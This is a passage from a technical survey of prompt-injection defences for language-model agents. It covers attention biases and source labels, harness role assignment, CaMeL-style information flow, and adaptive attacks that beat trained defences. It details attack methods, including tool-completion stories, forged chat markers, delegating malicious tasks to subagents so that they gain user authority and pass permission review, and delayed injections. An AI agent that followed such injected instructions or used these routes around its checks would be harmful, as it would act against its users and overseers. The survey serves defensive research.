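where $E_{\text{org}}$ holds one learned vector per ring. The number $\alpha$ starts at 0.1, and training can raise it if the label becomes too weak beside the token's own vector.

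The second part changes attention. When a model processes token $i$, the attention score of an earlier token $j$ normally depends on two vectors, a query $q_i$ computed from token $i$ and a key $k_j$ computed from token $j$, each of length $d_k$. The new design adds a bias that depends only on the two rings:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

The table $B$ has sixteen entries and is the same in every layer. Before the final stage of training, Zhang and colleagues set fourteen of them to zero. The other two, which apply when the assistant's or the user's tokens read from Ring 3, start at a large negative number, $-\delta$. The penalty on the user's tokens closes an indirect route, in which the email influences a later user message, which the assistant then reads. System tokens need no penalty if they all come first, because tokens can read only from earlier ones.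 But an application that inserted a system message after the email would open another indirect route.

The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the assistant is choosing its next word and can read from two tokens. One is in the user's request and has a score of 2, and the other is in the email and has a score of 3. The email's token receives a weight of $e^3/(e^2+e^3)$, or 73%. With a bias of −5, its score falls to −2 and its weight becomes

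$$\frac{e^{3-5}}{e^{2} + e^{3-5}} = \frac{0.135}{7.389 + 0.135} \approx 0.018$$

which is 1.8%. The bias divides the odds in the email's favour by $e^5$, or about 148, but no finite bias reduces them to zero. If the email's token had scored 8 before the bias, it would have a weight of 73% again.

The amount of text matters too. With the same bias, 1,000 email tokens that each score 3 would together receive 15% of the total weight alongside 100 request tokens that each score 2. A much larger bias would make the email's weight negligible, but then the assistant could hardly read the email. The paper does not give the value of $\delta$.

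### Forging a label and outweighing it

No wording can change the email's Ring 3 label, so Zhang and colleagues argue that an automated search has no signal to follow. This is a good argument against forgery, but an attacker doesn't need to change the label. The email's words still affect its keys, and so its attention scores, which a search can optimize. In the designs without a bias, the words and the label feed into the same computation, and the words may have the stronger effect.

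Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attacker can outweigh the label in Llama-3-8B. They used four sets of fixed attacks, one of them built like the training data, and two white-box attacks, GCG and Neural Exec. Both white-box attacks use the model's weights to optimise text around the injected instruction. The middle column gives results for a model with the same final training but no labels.

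| Attack | Undefended | Same training, no labels | Provenance-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP (similar to training data) | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GCG, white-box | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Neural Exec, white-box | 48.4% | 19.7% | 1.6% |

Training alone accounts for most of the improvement against GCG. The labels matter more against Neural Exec, though the paper's figures here are inconsistent. Elsewhere it gives 47.8% for the undefended model and 0.87% for the defended one. The searches ran for 2,000 steps but looked for text that would work across many inputs. Kariyappa and Suh attacked one input at a time, which is usually easier, so the two sets of GCG results aren't comparable.

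The attention bias provides nearly all of the protection. When the researchers set it to zero in the finished model and left the label vectors in place, the fixed attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, far more often than against the undefended model. This is probably because the bias hid the injected text during training, so the model never had to learn to ignore it.

The other designs had mixed results against attacks that adapt to the model. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o repeatedly refine injections against models trained on three datasets. Segment embeddings lowered the injections' success rate from 60.1% to 42.8%, from 86.5% to 65.4%, and from 34.6% to 30.3%. Adaptive jailbreaks still succeeded at least 96% of the time. The researchers had not expected the embeddings to stop jailbreaks, because they had not trained the models against them. A source label also helps little when the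 harmful request comes from the user.

The ASIDE results come from fixed collections of attacks, so they don't show how well it would resist a search directed against it.

### The tool-completion attack

An attacker can also mislead the model about the state of the task without changing the label. Ma and colleagues introduced the tool-completion attack, in which the tool result describes the user's task as finished and the user as satisfied, then leads into a new instruction. The attack resembles a forged conversation but uses ordinary prose, so the attacker doesn't need to know the chat template.

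The instruction was to print "Hacked", and an attack succeeded if the word appeared in the output. Attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time on o3-mini, 91.4% on GPT-4o and 60.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. The attack does not always need the story about the finished task. A bare instruction in the tool result succeeded 100% of the time on o3-mini and 79% on GPT-4o, but only 24% on Llama.

A correct label may not be enough to stop this attack. Tools often report that a task is complete, and an agent has to believe such reports to do its work. Ma and colleagues responded with context-aware hierarchical learning (CAHL), which adds a third vector to each token:

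$$x_i = E_{\text{tok}}[t_i] + E_{\text{seg}}[h_i] + \lambda\, c_i$$

The model computes $c_i$ in two steps. It first summarises each segment separately, so that the email cannot affect the summary of the user's request. It then combines the summaries to take account of how the segments relate to one another. Training sets $\lambda$, the weight of this vector. Unlike a label, $c_i$ depends on the text, so an attacker who writes the email can partly influence it.

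When the researchers added attacks to the training data for Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of the tool-completion attack fell from 56.7% to 4.3% with control tokens only, from 57.5% to 3.2% with segment embeddings, and from 44.9% to 1.3% with CAHL.

The researchers read all 372 responses from each model trained without attacks and recorded what the model had done. The results pointed to a different conclusion than the figures for these models, which suggest that segment embeddings are useless here.

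| Response | Control tokens | Segment embeddings | CAHL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out the injected instruction | 70 | 6 | 0 |
| Processed the instruction as data | 132 | 194 | 157 |
| Ignored it or reported a problem | 158 | 166 | 211 |
| Other | 12 | 6 | 4 |

Most of the responses counted as successful attacks included the injected text without obeying it, for instance by quoting it in an error report. Segment embeddings reduced the share of responses that actually obeyed from 19% to under 2%, although the automatic count of successes rose slightly. Other tests that search the output for a word, including those by Wu and colleagues, may also overstate how often models obey.

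CAHL is still vulnerable, even though its column shows no obedience. When the researchers gave the agents an email tool and changed the instruction to sending a fake email, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with control tokens, 81% with segment embeddings and 56% with CAHL. GCG attacks succeeded 79.3% of the time with control tokens, 38.5% with segment embeddings and 37.0% with CAHL, so CAHL was barely better than segment embeddings against GCG.

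### Tests with forged markers

Edelman and colleagues note that several designs of this kind were not tested on forged markers. This is a serious gap, because their own experiments showed that a model can resist every attack of one type and none of another. But some relevant results exist. Two of the studies report how often StruQ's forged exchange, written in the format's own style, succeeded:

| Study and training | Control tokens | Segment embeddings | CAHL |
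|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, no attacks in training | 92.8% | 59.6% | not tested |
| Wu and colleagues, attacks in training | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Ma and colleagues, no attacks in training | 99.0% | 61.5% | 38.0% |
| Ma and colleagues, attacks in training | 54.8% | 8.7% | 2.4% |

When the training data contained no attacks, the models with labels still followed the injected instruction between 38% and 62% of the time, even though every token of the forged exchange had the correct label. An unforgeable label is therefore not enough if the model gives it too little weight. As with control tokens, ordinary training examples do little to increase that weight. Adding attacks, including forged exchanges, to the training data made the labels far more effective.

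Zverev and colleagues also ran this attack and found that ASIDE was the only one of their three designs that protected consistently. Kariyappa and Suh measured success rates of zero when the label was present at every layer, but the test was not demanding, because their version of the attack succeeded only 3.8% of the time against undefended models. Zhang and colleagues report results for whole datasets but not separately for forged markers.

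The tests of these forged exchanges were all single-turn, with one instruction and one block of data. They don't show how a labelled model would respond to a whole forged conversation inside an agent's tool result, the attack that Edelman and colleagues found so effective against current models.

### How much of the document counts as untrusted

The near-perfect results for Provenance-Aware Transformers have a different problem. Zhang and colleagues made each training example by inserting an attack at a random point in an ordinary passage, then assigning the passage to Ring 2 and only the attack to Ring 3. Ring 3 therefore never contained anything the model needed, so the model could give every correct answer by ignoring Ring 3.

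A real application can't identify which sentence of an email is the attack. If it could, it could delete that sentence and would need no special model. The researchers recommend the simple policy of putting all untrusted outside content in Ring 3, but that would put the whole email in the ring that the model has learned to ignore.

The evaluation seems to have the same flaw. The SEP test examples are a held-out part of the same dataset, so only the attack is in Ring 3. The paper doesn't specify the labels for the other three sets, but in an additional jailbreak test, the researchers put the harmful prompts "in the same Ring3 channel as ordinary prompt injections" and the original task in other rings. This suggests that they labelled only the injected text as untrusted throughout. If so, the results show that the model can ignore text that the software has already singled out. The comparison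 with other defences would also be unfair, because those had to find the injection themselves.

The usefulness test compared each Provenance-Aware model's answers to 805 general requests with those of the original model, where 50% means equal quality. The Provenance-Aware versions scored 48.8% on Llama, 60.9% on Qwen and 42.7% on Mistral. The test was not designed to measure whether a model can summarise an untrusted document in Ring 3 or answer questions about it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design suppresses legitimate content in Ring 3 as strongly as it suppresses an attack. They suggest separate rings for trusted and untrusted documents, or a weaker bias combined with a detector. Separate rings would require the application to decide which documents to trust before the model reads them.

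The designs without an attention bias (segment embeddings, ASIDE and labels at every layer) avoid this problem. They mark the whole block of data as data, and the training examples include tasks that require using that data, such as correcting the grammar of a sentence, so the model learns to use labelled text without obeying it. An agent that summarises email needs this ability because the useful parts of the message and the line about the bank account come from the same sender and have the same label.

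## When the software assigns the wrong label

If the application passes a stranger's email as the user's message, the email gets the user's label. A model that follows labels perfectly will then obey the stranger, even if nobody can forge the labels.

### How agent software assigns roles

The harness is the software around a model. Before each call to the model, it collects the system prompt, the conversation, tool results, stored notes and instruction files, and gives each piece a role. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the harnesses of six coding agents and sorted the model's input into three levels. The highest level covers everything placed above ordinary user messages.

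| Level | What the harnesses put there |
|---|---|
| Tool | Ordinary project files that the agent opens or searches |
| User | Project instruction files in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI; the body of a skill (stored instructions for a kind of task) when the agent uses it |
| System | Project instruction files in Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode; descriptions of installed skills; the settings of custom subagents (helper agents with their own conversations) |

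Codex gives the instruction file AGENTS.md user-level authority, while Kimi and OpenCode give it system-level authority. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) classifies configuration files inside a project as untrusted, because any contributor can edit them. It counts only the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted. By that standard, Kimi and OpenCode give an untrusted file the highest level of authority.

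Text can also move to a higher trust level. A malicious tool result normally disappears when the session ends, but *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes how such text can spread into memory files, skills or configuration files, which the harness later loads under a higher role.

### Delegated tasks that become user messages

He and colleagues tested several ways for text to rise like this. If $P(c)$ is the level at which content $c$ first reached the agent and $P_k(c)$ is its level in a later prompt, they define escalation as

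$$P_k(c) > P(c), \qquad \text{where tool} < \text{user} < \text{system}$$

Untrusted text gets a trusted label mainly through delegation. An agent reads a task in a project file and hands it to a subagent. The harness starts a new conversation for the subagent and enters the task as a user message, without recording that it came from a file.

In one demonstration, a project's documentation contained instructions for Codex, running GPT-5.5, to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the computer. Codex inspected the server's code and refused. When the documentation instead led Codex to delegate the task to a subagent, the subagent started the server. The researchers then turned on automatic permission review, in which a second model reads the conversation and approves or blocks each action. This second model rated the action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly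 approved this exact action".

The full experiment had 13 harmful goals, such as stealing credentials, deleting a database or opening a backdoor. The researchers tried each goal up to ten times, with the malicious code in plain view. For comparison, they tested three attacks that stayed at the tool level: an instruction presented as a required check, forged reasoning and forged chat markers.

| Harness and model | Goals achieved by the best tool-level attack | Goals achieved by delegation | Delegation: success per attempt |
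|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code offer permission review. With it on, every tool-level attack failed, but delegation attacks still achieved all 13 goals on each product. Per attempt, they succeeded 37.1% of the time on Claude Code, 100% on Codex and 59.1% on Qwen Code.

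The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the role. A subagent receives the task under a new tag, but also in a fresh conversation without the documentation that contained the task. The tool-level attacks were also more conspicuous, and the models often recognised them as injections. The reviewer's stated reason and a test on Codex are better evidence that the user role itself mattered. The test used a persistent goal, which the harness keeps resending to the agent as a user message until the work is finished. This method needs no subagent, and it also achieved all 13 attack goals.

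He and colleagues reached the system level by using delegation to run a script that installed a malicious subagent. When the user later asked for the project's server, the subagent altered the server's code. When the subagent's system prompt stated the harmful change, Claude Code never made it, while OpenCode made it for all 13 goals. When the harmful code was in a separate file, the attack achieved every goal on every harness. An attacker who can run an installation script already has a good deal of control, so this second stage is useful mainly because it makes the attack outlast the session.

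### Pasted text and an injectable benchmark

Users can give a stranger's text their own authority by pasting it into the chat. If a user pastes in the email and asks whether it looks genuine, the message's user tag also covers the stranger's words. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, warned that a defence that fully trusts the user's input fails if someone can trick the user into pasting untrusted text. Later work often still trusts that input. For example, *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) explicitly counts pasted text as the user's.

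The flaw that exposed over 60% of AgentDojo's task pairs was in its default runner, the program that carries out the tests. Edelman and colleagues found it by following the benchmark's own procedure for making attacks. Even a model that read roles perfectly could not have prevented these attacks, because they succeeded before the agent acted. Edelman and colleagues don't explain the mechanism, so it is unclear whether the runner assigned a wrong role or failed in some other way.

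### Labels that the model doesn't have to obey

Some defences keep the labels in ordinary software and use them to restrict what the agent can do. The best-known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant between two models. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that can't call tools.

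If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model receives only that request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model summarise it and displays the result. Only the quarantined model receives the line about the bank account. It may obey that line, but the most it can do is return a bad summary. The agent doesn't transfer any money because the program has no step for doing so.

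Separating the models protects the choice of steps but not the values used in them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The plan must include sending an email, and the quarantined model supplies the address. A malicious email could therefore make that model return the attacker's address.

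CaMeL prevents this by running the program in its own interpreter, which tracks where every value came from. If the program computes $y$ from the values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

$$\text{sources}(y) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \text{sources}(x_i)$$

The address came from the email, so it is as untrusted as the email. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against that tool's policy. The policy for sending email might allow trusted recipients and require the user's approval for any others. *SPA* (2026) explains that CaMeL's labels, called capabilities, also record who may receive each piece of data. A policy can therefore keep private data from leaking too.

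### Security and completed tasks

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews defences that work outside the model and cites CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack of the kinds it was designed to stop succeeded.

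An independent test found a larger drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked the attack in all 588 attacked runs that finished, but each model completed only 18 of 48 runs without an attack. With the policies off, the models completed 32 and 34 of 48, and attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 finished runs.

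In these tests, separating the two models provided most of the protection, and the policies greatly reduced the number of completed tasks. Separation worked partly because about two thirds of the pairs of tasks and attacks were easy to block, since the attacker needed an action that the user's task would never put into the plan, such as a transfer during a request to summarise transactions. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) likewise found that CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks without its policies.

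Planning in advance works badly when the right steps depend on what the agent finds. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97 and adds 60 new ones. In these, the agent must revise its plan and follow some helpful instructions from outside sources, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The table gives results for GPT-4o. Progent has a model turn the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, which software then enforces. DRIFT can partly revise its plan as it works.

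| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models tested, so its perfect security score here means little. Meta-SecAlign, the Llama model trained to ignore injections, completed 55.0% of the tasks and let 9.0% of attacks through.

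Garby and colleagues built an agent that recovered some of the lost tasks. Its planner can approve the use of particular untrusted values before reading any of them. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs, and across three models only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent this kind of attack, because the user chose to let an untrusted file determine the payment.

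CaMeL also doesn't protect the text that the user reads. A malicious email can succeed by making a summary misleading, without causing any forbidden action. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL explicitly excludes such attacks from its goals.

### The first label has to be right

CaMeL doesn't need a model to respect a tag, but its checks depend on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues call the assignment of these labels the trusted computing base of the whole approach, meaning the part that everything else relies on. They found it under-specified in every system they reviewed. They expect real deployments to fail when software has to decide which passage of a message, or which other agent, a piece of text came from. FIDES, a similar defence, treats text as trusted if the developer forgot to label it.

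Labeling pasted text as trusted can be a serious mistake. CaMeL's privileged model reads the user's entire message before it writes the program, so an instruction in a pasted email could become a step in that program. Labels can also go wrong later. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted after the program inserted it into a longer text.

Summaries create the same problem in long conversations. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read at once, the harness has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the summary went back into the conversation as a user message.

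Defences like Progent treat the latest user message as the user's request, so they may base their permissions on the summary. Fei and colleagues tested a version of Progent that writes a new policy for each request, because the agent completed 68% of later tasks that way and only 12% when Progent kept the first policy. In their example, a user asks about spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment, but the summary then lists it as unfinished work, and the next policy allows it.

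Better summaries solve only part of this problem. Leading models usually flag injected instructions, but they rarely flag a false account number that looks like ordinary data. In one test, the user gave the correct account for the rent, and a notice from the attacker gave a different one. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

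Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any defence that sees only text and not who wrote it. Let $p_L$ be the probability that it allows an action based on a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the probability that it allows one based on the attacker's record. Then

$$p_L - p_A \le \text{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the texts the defence receives in the two cases. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they can always be told apart. A perfect copy of a legitimate notice makes the distance 0, so the defence must accept the copy as often as the original.

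One remedy is to base the policy only on the user's own messages. Software authenticates each message when it arrives and keeps it word for word alongside the summary, which the agent still reads. With this protection, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 AgentDojo runs under attack.

*Compaction Laundering* (2026) found another weakness, in how some coding agents prepare a conversation for summarising. They flatten it into plain text with typed speaker labels, so a stranger can forge a user's message by typing the user's label in a file. Four agents that kept each message's role as separate data did not have this weakness. But if the summary becomes a user message, the stranger's text can still gain the user's authority.

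### What remains untested

The final check in most of these systems is a fixed rule, so an attacker can't get past it by persuasion, as they might with a model. But Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for these systems comes from fixed sets of attacks, which made earlier defences look stronger than they were. They call for independent tests in which the attacker knows the defence and adapts to it, and they ran a small test of this kind on Progent with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent.

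Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to make its policy-writing model grant more permissions succeeded 2.6% of the time. Disguising the instruction for that attack may also have made it less convincing to the agent, so the 2.6% rate could be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of tasks under attack instead of 45.2%, and it needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers did not test attacks optimised with access to the model's weights, or attacks that use only actions the policy already allows.

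*INFUSE* (2026) reports less encouraging results from adapting controls in CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a command line. In tests with five models, neither control measurably reduced successful attacks, though the paper's conclusion applies only to these adapted versions. One possible reason is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so a policy that permits it may rule out very little.

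## What adaptive attackers achieve against trained defences

A fixed set of attacks shows how a defence handles text written without knowledge of it. Real attackers can read about the defence and revise their attacks based on the results. Researchers imitate them with adaptive attacks, which they design or tune against the defence they are testing. StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign stopped nearly all hand-written attacks in their developers' tests, but the strongest adaptive attacks beat all three most of the time.

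### How a small success rate grows

Participants in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran succeeded in only 0.5% of their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.005$, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts and 99% after 1,000. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini says that a defence that works 70% of the time just means an attacker has to try four times. The formula puts the chance of at least one success in four attempts at $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%.

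But real attempts are not independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. By the formula, they should have succeeded in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. They didn't spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the gap. The scenarios probably also differed in difficulty. If attacks succeed 1% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half, the average rate is 0.5%. After 1,000 attempts per scenario, the attacker would have succeeded in about half of the scenarios, not the 99% given by the formula.

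Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows a similar pattern. According to VentureBeat, injections against an agent that operates a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts and over 99% after 25.

The formula can also underestimate attackers, because they learn. In the competition, successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models became more frequent somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found strategies they could reuse. One participant's 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. Once the first had worked, the others were much more likely to succeed than the average rate would suggest.

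### What the attacker can see

Adaptive tests differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. White-box attacks such as GCG use the model's weights to calculate gradients, which estimate how a change to the text would affect the output. These attacks are realistic against open-weight models, including those defended with StruQ and SecAlign, but not against models that only their developers can run.

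In a black-box test, the attacker can only send text and see what comes back. The attacker can be another language model, as in OpenAI's IH-Challenge training. Some of these tests also give the attacker the probabilities of the target's outputs, or a detector's confidence score, which makes progress easier to measure. Human teams usually see only the agent's replies and actions, but they can think of approaches that an automated search doesn't try.

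### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used all of these methods to attack twelve published defences, choosing for each the ones they thought most likely to work. The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the results at USENIX Security in 2026. They allowed a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, rather than how much effort it would take.

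| Defence | Method | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off text with delimiters | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised text to the prompt, against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | every case tested |
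| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections with a separate model | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model repeating a secret word | over 80% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent on a different task and compares tool calls | 95% |

These figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The result for MELON assumes an attacker who knows how it works; without that knowledge, the rate was 76%. In Lee and colleagues' test, forged messages succeeded at most 3% of the time when the user's request was repeated, but the adaptive attack got around this defence by presenting the attacker's task as a step that the user's task required. Emphasising the user's request doesn't help much if the model treats the attacker's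 task as part of that request.

The attack on StruQ used a language model trained by reinforcement learning to make the target print a certain word. Most of its successful attacks imitated a system prompt. The published example begins with the plain word "System" and continues in the style of a developer's instructions. It contains neither StruQ's control tokens nor near copies of them, so the filter had nothing to remove. The tags still correctly marked the text as data, but the target model obeyed it.

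A language model searched for injections against Meta-SecAlign on 80 of AgentDojo's task pairs, using up to 800 queries per pair. The table compares Meta-SecAlign with the undefended Llama model and two closed models. The fixed attack is a standard template from AgentDojo.

| Model | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | 35% | 100% | 14 |
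| Llama 3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Meta-SecAlign greatly reduced the success of the fixed attack but hardly reduced that of the search, though the search took longer. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack completely, but the search still succeeded against it in three quarters of cases. The published examples of successful attacks on AgentDojo are mostly disguised as notices from an organiser or administrator, or as company policy. They change the content of the tool result but not the tags.

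Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to rule out tricks that only fooled the scoring, but they may have missed attacks that exploited the flaw in AgentDojo's test runner. Automated attackers do find such tricks. In an early test on StruQ, the attacker learned to repeat the target word many times. It scored highly because language models tend to echo repeated text, which is not evidence that the defence failed.

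The researchers also offered $20,000 in prizes to human attackers, and more than 500 people took part. People and the automated search attacked the same defence in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, since many people tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

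Most individual submissions failed. For example, 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini when the defence repeated the user's request. Reporting only this rate would make the defence look almost perfect.

An unfamiliar form of attack can also get past training without any search. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested injections that stay inactive until the user later sends a particular harmless message. Meta-SecAlign stopped every ordinary injection in 2,002 AgentDojo runs, but 11.8% of the delayed ones worked. When a delayed injection activated, it was already in the conversation history and the newest message came from the user. Meta-SecAlign's single-turn training had not covered this situation.

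### Redirecting the model's attention

SecAlign's developers tested it against GCG, which rarely succeeded. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, argue that this was due more to GCG's weakness than to SecAlign's strength. They compared GCG, which uses the model's gradients to choose which changes to try, with a version that tried random changes. Averaged over several runs, the two did about equally well, so the gradients gave the search little useful guidance.

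Their own attack first uses the weights to search for text that makes the model attend to the injected instruction and neglect everything else, including the user's request. It then runs GCG from that better starting point. The researchers tested it on 40 examples in which the injection told the model to print "Hacked", and varied the number of tokens the search could choose.

| Tokens | Llama-3-8B: GCG | Llama-3-8B: attention attack | Mistral-7B: GCG | Mistral-7B: attention attack |
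|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

Both models were trained with SecAlign. The first five extra tokens nearly tripled the attack's success on Llama, but the researchers placed them before the instruction instead of after it, so the placement may matter as much as the number. An attacker who controls a whole web page has room for far more than 35 tokens. Pandya and colleagues therefore propose testing defences with growing token budgets. Against a strong defence, success should rise only slightly even when the budget rises a lot.

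StruQ did worse. GCG alone succeeded on 28 of the 40 examples for Mistral and 23 for Llama. The attention attack succeeded on 10 of the 12 examples where GCG had failed for Mistral and 8 of the 17 for Llama, bringing the totals to 95% and 78%.

This attack also didn't change the tags. The filter still removed any delimiters from the data, and the search changed only the text around the injected instruction. But the attacker needed the model's weights and the complete prompt, including the user's request. Pandya and colleagues assume this access to find the worst case, though they call the assumption "often unrealistic".

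*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) gives the attacker even more access, including copies of the model saved during its defensive training. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. On 20 examples with varied instructions, it succeeded 80% of the time against SecAlign on Llama, compared with 15% for GCG with the same number of steps. Outsiders would rarely have those copies, but developers do and could use them to find weaknesses before release.

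### An attack on the delimiters

The adaptive attack in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) targets the tags. To get past the filters in StruQ and SecAlign, it replaces the delimiters with ordinary tokens that have similar vectors, much like the substitutes Zhan and colleagues later tested.

The tests used two benchmarks with many user tasks and injected tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the model performed the attacker's task.

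| Llama-3-8B | OpenPromptInjection: GCG | With substitute delimiters | MMLU-PI: GCG | With substitute delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The substitutes helped GCG in all four comparisons on defended models, though the samples contained only 50 and 25 cases. They had little effect without GCG. Adding them to a hand-written attack raised its score against StruQ from 0.03 to 0.09 on the first benchmark and lowered it against SecAlign from 0.06 to 0.04. Jia and colleagues suggest that the substitutes made the hand-written attack too long for the models to process well.

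GCG without substitutes also did much better here than in SecAlign's own evaluation. Jia and colleagues point out that the original tests mainly used one injected instruction, to print "Hacked". A defence can do well on that instruction and still fail on others.

Jia and colleagues also dispute that the two defences leave ordinary performance intact. The original evaluations compared each of the defended and undefended models with an older third model and found similar results. When they compared the defended and undefended models directly, a judge preferred StruQ's answers to the undefended model's only 22% of the time, and SecAlign's 36% of the time. On one benchmark of ordinary tasks, scores fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign. On the other, they fell from 0.45 to 0.35 and 0.34 respectively.

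GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the attacker's tasks under a hand-written attack. These scores are close to its 0.71 and 0.73 on ordinary tasks, so it seems to have resisted few injections. But Jia and colleagues treat a prompt as an instruction and data joined into one string. If the model received that string as a single user message, the injected text had the same priority as the user's instructions, and the model had no reason under the hierarchy to ignore it.

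### Public competitions

In spring 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in a competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). More than 62,000 of their about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model failed at least once in each of the 44 scenarios. The success rate per session, rather than per attempt, was 27.1% for injections through outside data and 5.7% for direct requests.

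The organisers collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attack per scenario worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks, the figure approached 100% for most models. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a good collection of successful attacks, rather than one trying ten untested ones.

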